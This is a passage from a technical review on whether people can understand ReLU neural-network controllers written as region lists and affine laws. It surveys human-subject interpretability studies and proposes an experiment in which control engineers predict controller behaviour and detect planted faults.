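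The two networks have only four and six hidden units, and neither controls a plant. Moon presents the method as a starting point for others and expects the full matrices to be too large for big networks. Moon also suggests, but does not test, using the scores to decide which units to prune. The method would suit a ReLU controller better than a smooth one in one respect, because ReLU slopes stay at zero or one throughout a region. An engineer would therefore need only one calculation per region, and its results would be exact up to the boundary.

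## Tests of whether people understand such descriptions

Whether regions and affine laws make a controller easier to understand depends on the reader. No published experiment seems to have given some people a list of a ReLU controller's regions, given others the network, and compared how well the two groups predicted or corrected the controller's behaviour. Neither Woods and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues tested their explanations on other people, and Wabartha and Pineau's six properties are criteria for judging a policy and don't measure how well readers understand it.

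Papers on explainability rarely report tests with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. A search by terms can miss some studies, but this one would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

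The nearest evidence comes from controllers written as trees, from simple predictive models, and from logical rules for robots.

### Controllers written as trees

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study with 34 people on ICCTs, the trees with linear formulas in their leaves that SPLIT-PO builds on. Participants rated the trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. One path through a Lunar Lander tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2 if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero.

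The result is encouraging because a leaf of this kind is a region with an affine law. But each branch tests one named variable, while a ReLU boundary usually depends on all of them. Paleja and colleagues also trained the trees to be small, and a converted network may have thousands of regions. The ratings also don't measure whether the participants' predictions were right. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on the same trees, lists as a limitation that end-users may not be able to interpret a continuous output, such as a steering angle, without further processing.

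In other studies, people had to work out what a policy would do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced cart-pole policies for five states each. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network, and rated both more highly. The paper does not report how often they were correct. The network had simplified weights and no activation functions, so it computed a single affine function. Participants said they would have given up if given the full network.

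Results also depend on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted an agent's decisions. The average score was 2.5 points higher with trees than with a text description, and 1.4 points higher with programs than with text. Among people with little experience of computer science, the order reversed, and scores were 2.2 points higher with text than with trees.

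*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) tested people on descriptions that, like region lists, came from a trained network. These were short logic programs extracted from the responses of a driving policy's units. Participants saw a program and the robot's camera image, then chose between two steering angles. They did better than random guessing, but they might have done so from the image alone, and the paper calls the experiment minimal.

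### How much arithmetic people can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested accuracy on a much larger scale in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network with three units per hidden layer. The logistic regression is close to a single affine law, because it computes a weighted sum plus a constant and then converts the result to a probability.

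Participants calculated each model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then had to say what the output would be if one input variable changed slightly, but had no space to redo the calculation.

| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

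People calculated the network's output about as accurately as the logistic regression's, probably because the worksheets for both consisted of similar sums. When the input changed, they did significantly worse with the network and were not clearly better than chance.

Exact rewriting could help people predict how changing an input affects a network's output. One network in the study has inputs a and b. At a = −85 and b = −17, its final score is −4.78, which means "no". If a becomes −89, sums in two hidden layers change on the worksheet. After rewriting, a single line shows that, with b fixed at −17, every a below about −6.8 falls in the same region and gives a score of −4.78. Slack and colleagues did not test whether people would do better with such a line, and someone would still have to find the right line in the list.

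Even a single affine law can be too long for people to work through in their heads. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public predicted apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two experiments, the model used two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions.

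People who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw eight did worse than even those who saw none. The single-law Lunar Lander controller also has eight gains per engine. An engineer with a calculator could easily handle eight terms, so the result is better evidence about reading a law at a glance than about analysing it.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The difference vanished in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also vanished in the fourth when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh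 and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. An equivalent warning for a controller would tell the engineer that the plant has entered a region it rarely visits.

However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the same coefficients to design the apartment. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and worked out which input would expose this. A control engineer checking a list of laws for faults is more like them than like the participants. Their experience suggests that exact coefficients can help an expert who is looking for a failure, though this evidence is anecdotal.

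### Judging behaviour over time

None of these tests covered what happens after many steps. A person can correctly calculate u = −1 at x = 6 for the two-unit controller without realising that the state will grow forever.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) came closer to this problem by testing whether people could check a robot team's behaviour from formulas in signal temporal logic. These formulas specify what must always be true, or must eventually happen, within given periods. The robots played capture the flag on a grid against opponents that stood still or were absent. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, deciding whether every plan that obeyed a set of rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules.

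The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 possible cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and when the rules allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This pattern is worrying for safety checks, which are meant to find failures.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident whether or not they were correct.

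The capture-the-flag task was harder than reading a region list in one way and easier in another. Readers had to consider every plan the rules allowed, whereas a controller and plant with no disturbances produce only one trajectory from each starting state. But following that trajectory through a region list requires repeated arithmetic, which the capture-the-flag rules did not. Even so, the study shows that people can understand every symbol in an exact description and still misjudge the behaviour it allows, and that experts' confidence is poor evidence that they have understood.

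### Measuring programs instead of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* replaces them with two measurements of the policy. It uses the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two can differ because a reader follows only one path through a decision tree to find an action.

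To compare policies fairly, the method first "unfolds" each one into plain Python code that does one operation at a time, without loops or fast matrix routines. For example, the linear policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, becomes three weighted sums and two comparisons. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of their size.

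The experiments covered about 40,000 policies trained to imitate larger networks, including linear policies, ordinary trees, small ReLU networks and oblique trees. Oblique trees branch on weighted sums, which makes their splits similar to the boundaries of ReLU regions. Trees counted as easier to understand than networks when measured by time per action, but a network could count as easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size.

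No type of policy offered the best balance between reward and either measure on every task. A network was best on Lunar Lander and a tree was best on the video game Pong. In the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, none of the small policies reached the target score. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

The two measures would probably give conflicting results for exact rewriting. For a network with two inputs and a single layer of 64 units, computing one output takes 192 multiplications, while the affine law for a known region takes two. But the complete table contains about 120 times as many numbers as the network, and a reader who searches it row by row may have to check thousands of inequalities to find the right region.

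Evidence that such measures predict human accuracy is mixed. Slack and colleagues counted the operations each model performed and found that, for trees, people's accuracy fell as the count rose, but they saw no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a formula's length or depth of nesting, although their formulas covered a fairly narrow range. The timing results agree with earlier user studies that favoured trees over networks, but only about broad types of model, not about which individual policies people understand.

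A more basic problem is that length and computation time do not measure whether a reader would notice the difference between a law that works and one that fails. For the one-kilogram cart, the laws u = −2p − 3v and u = −2p + 3v have the same length and take the same time to compute, but the first brings the cart to its mark and the second drives it away.

### An experiment that would settle the question

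A direct test would show four groups of control engineers the same controller, described in a different format for each group. All the groups would also receive the plant's equations and limits.

| Format | What the group receives | What a perfect reader could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network | All weights and biases | Nothing, given enough time |
| Full region list | Every region and its law | Nothing, given enough time |
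| Merged list | A few approximate laws | Anything that merging removed |
| Trajectories | Plots from selected starting states | Behaviour from other states |

Each engineer would have a calculator, a time limit and three tasks:

1. Predict the control input at several states, and how it would change if one variable changed.
2. Decide whether someone has altered the controller, and find the fault if there is one.
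3. For a list of starting states, say whether the plant will stay within its limits.

Simulation or reachability analysis would supply the correct answers for a prediction task. A similar task has already worked with summaries of behaviour. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people studied a summary of an agent's policy and then predicted its actions in states the summary left out.

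The four-region controller from earlier shows why the tasks need separate scores. Suppose the researchers replace the law for its top region with u = −1, which lets every state above 5 grow past the limit. The full list contains the fault, but the reader must combine the law with the plant to find it. A plotted trajectory shows the failure clearly if it starts above 5, but not at all if it starts below 4.5. A merged list might look almost the same with or without the fault, because merging can absorb the rarely visited top region.

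Half of the controllers should have no fault, so that engineers gain no advantage by approving every controller. The engineers should also rate their confidence in each answer. A fifth group should receive only a simulator that runs the controller from any chosen state, since most engineers already have one. If engineers are no better at finding faults with the region list than with the simulator, the list has little practical value for finding faults, even if they do much better with it than with the raw network.

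Recruiting enough engineers would be the main obstacle. If each engineer judged only one controller, the researchers would need about 150 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%. They would need far fewer if they gave each person many controllers, as Siu and colleagues did with their 30 cases. They should also vary the number of regions, for instance 5, 50 and 500, because a list of regions that is short enough to help may become useless as it grows.
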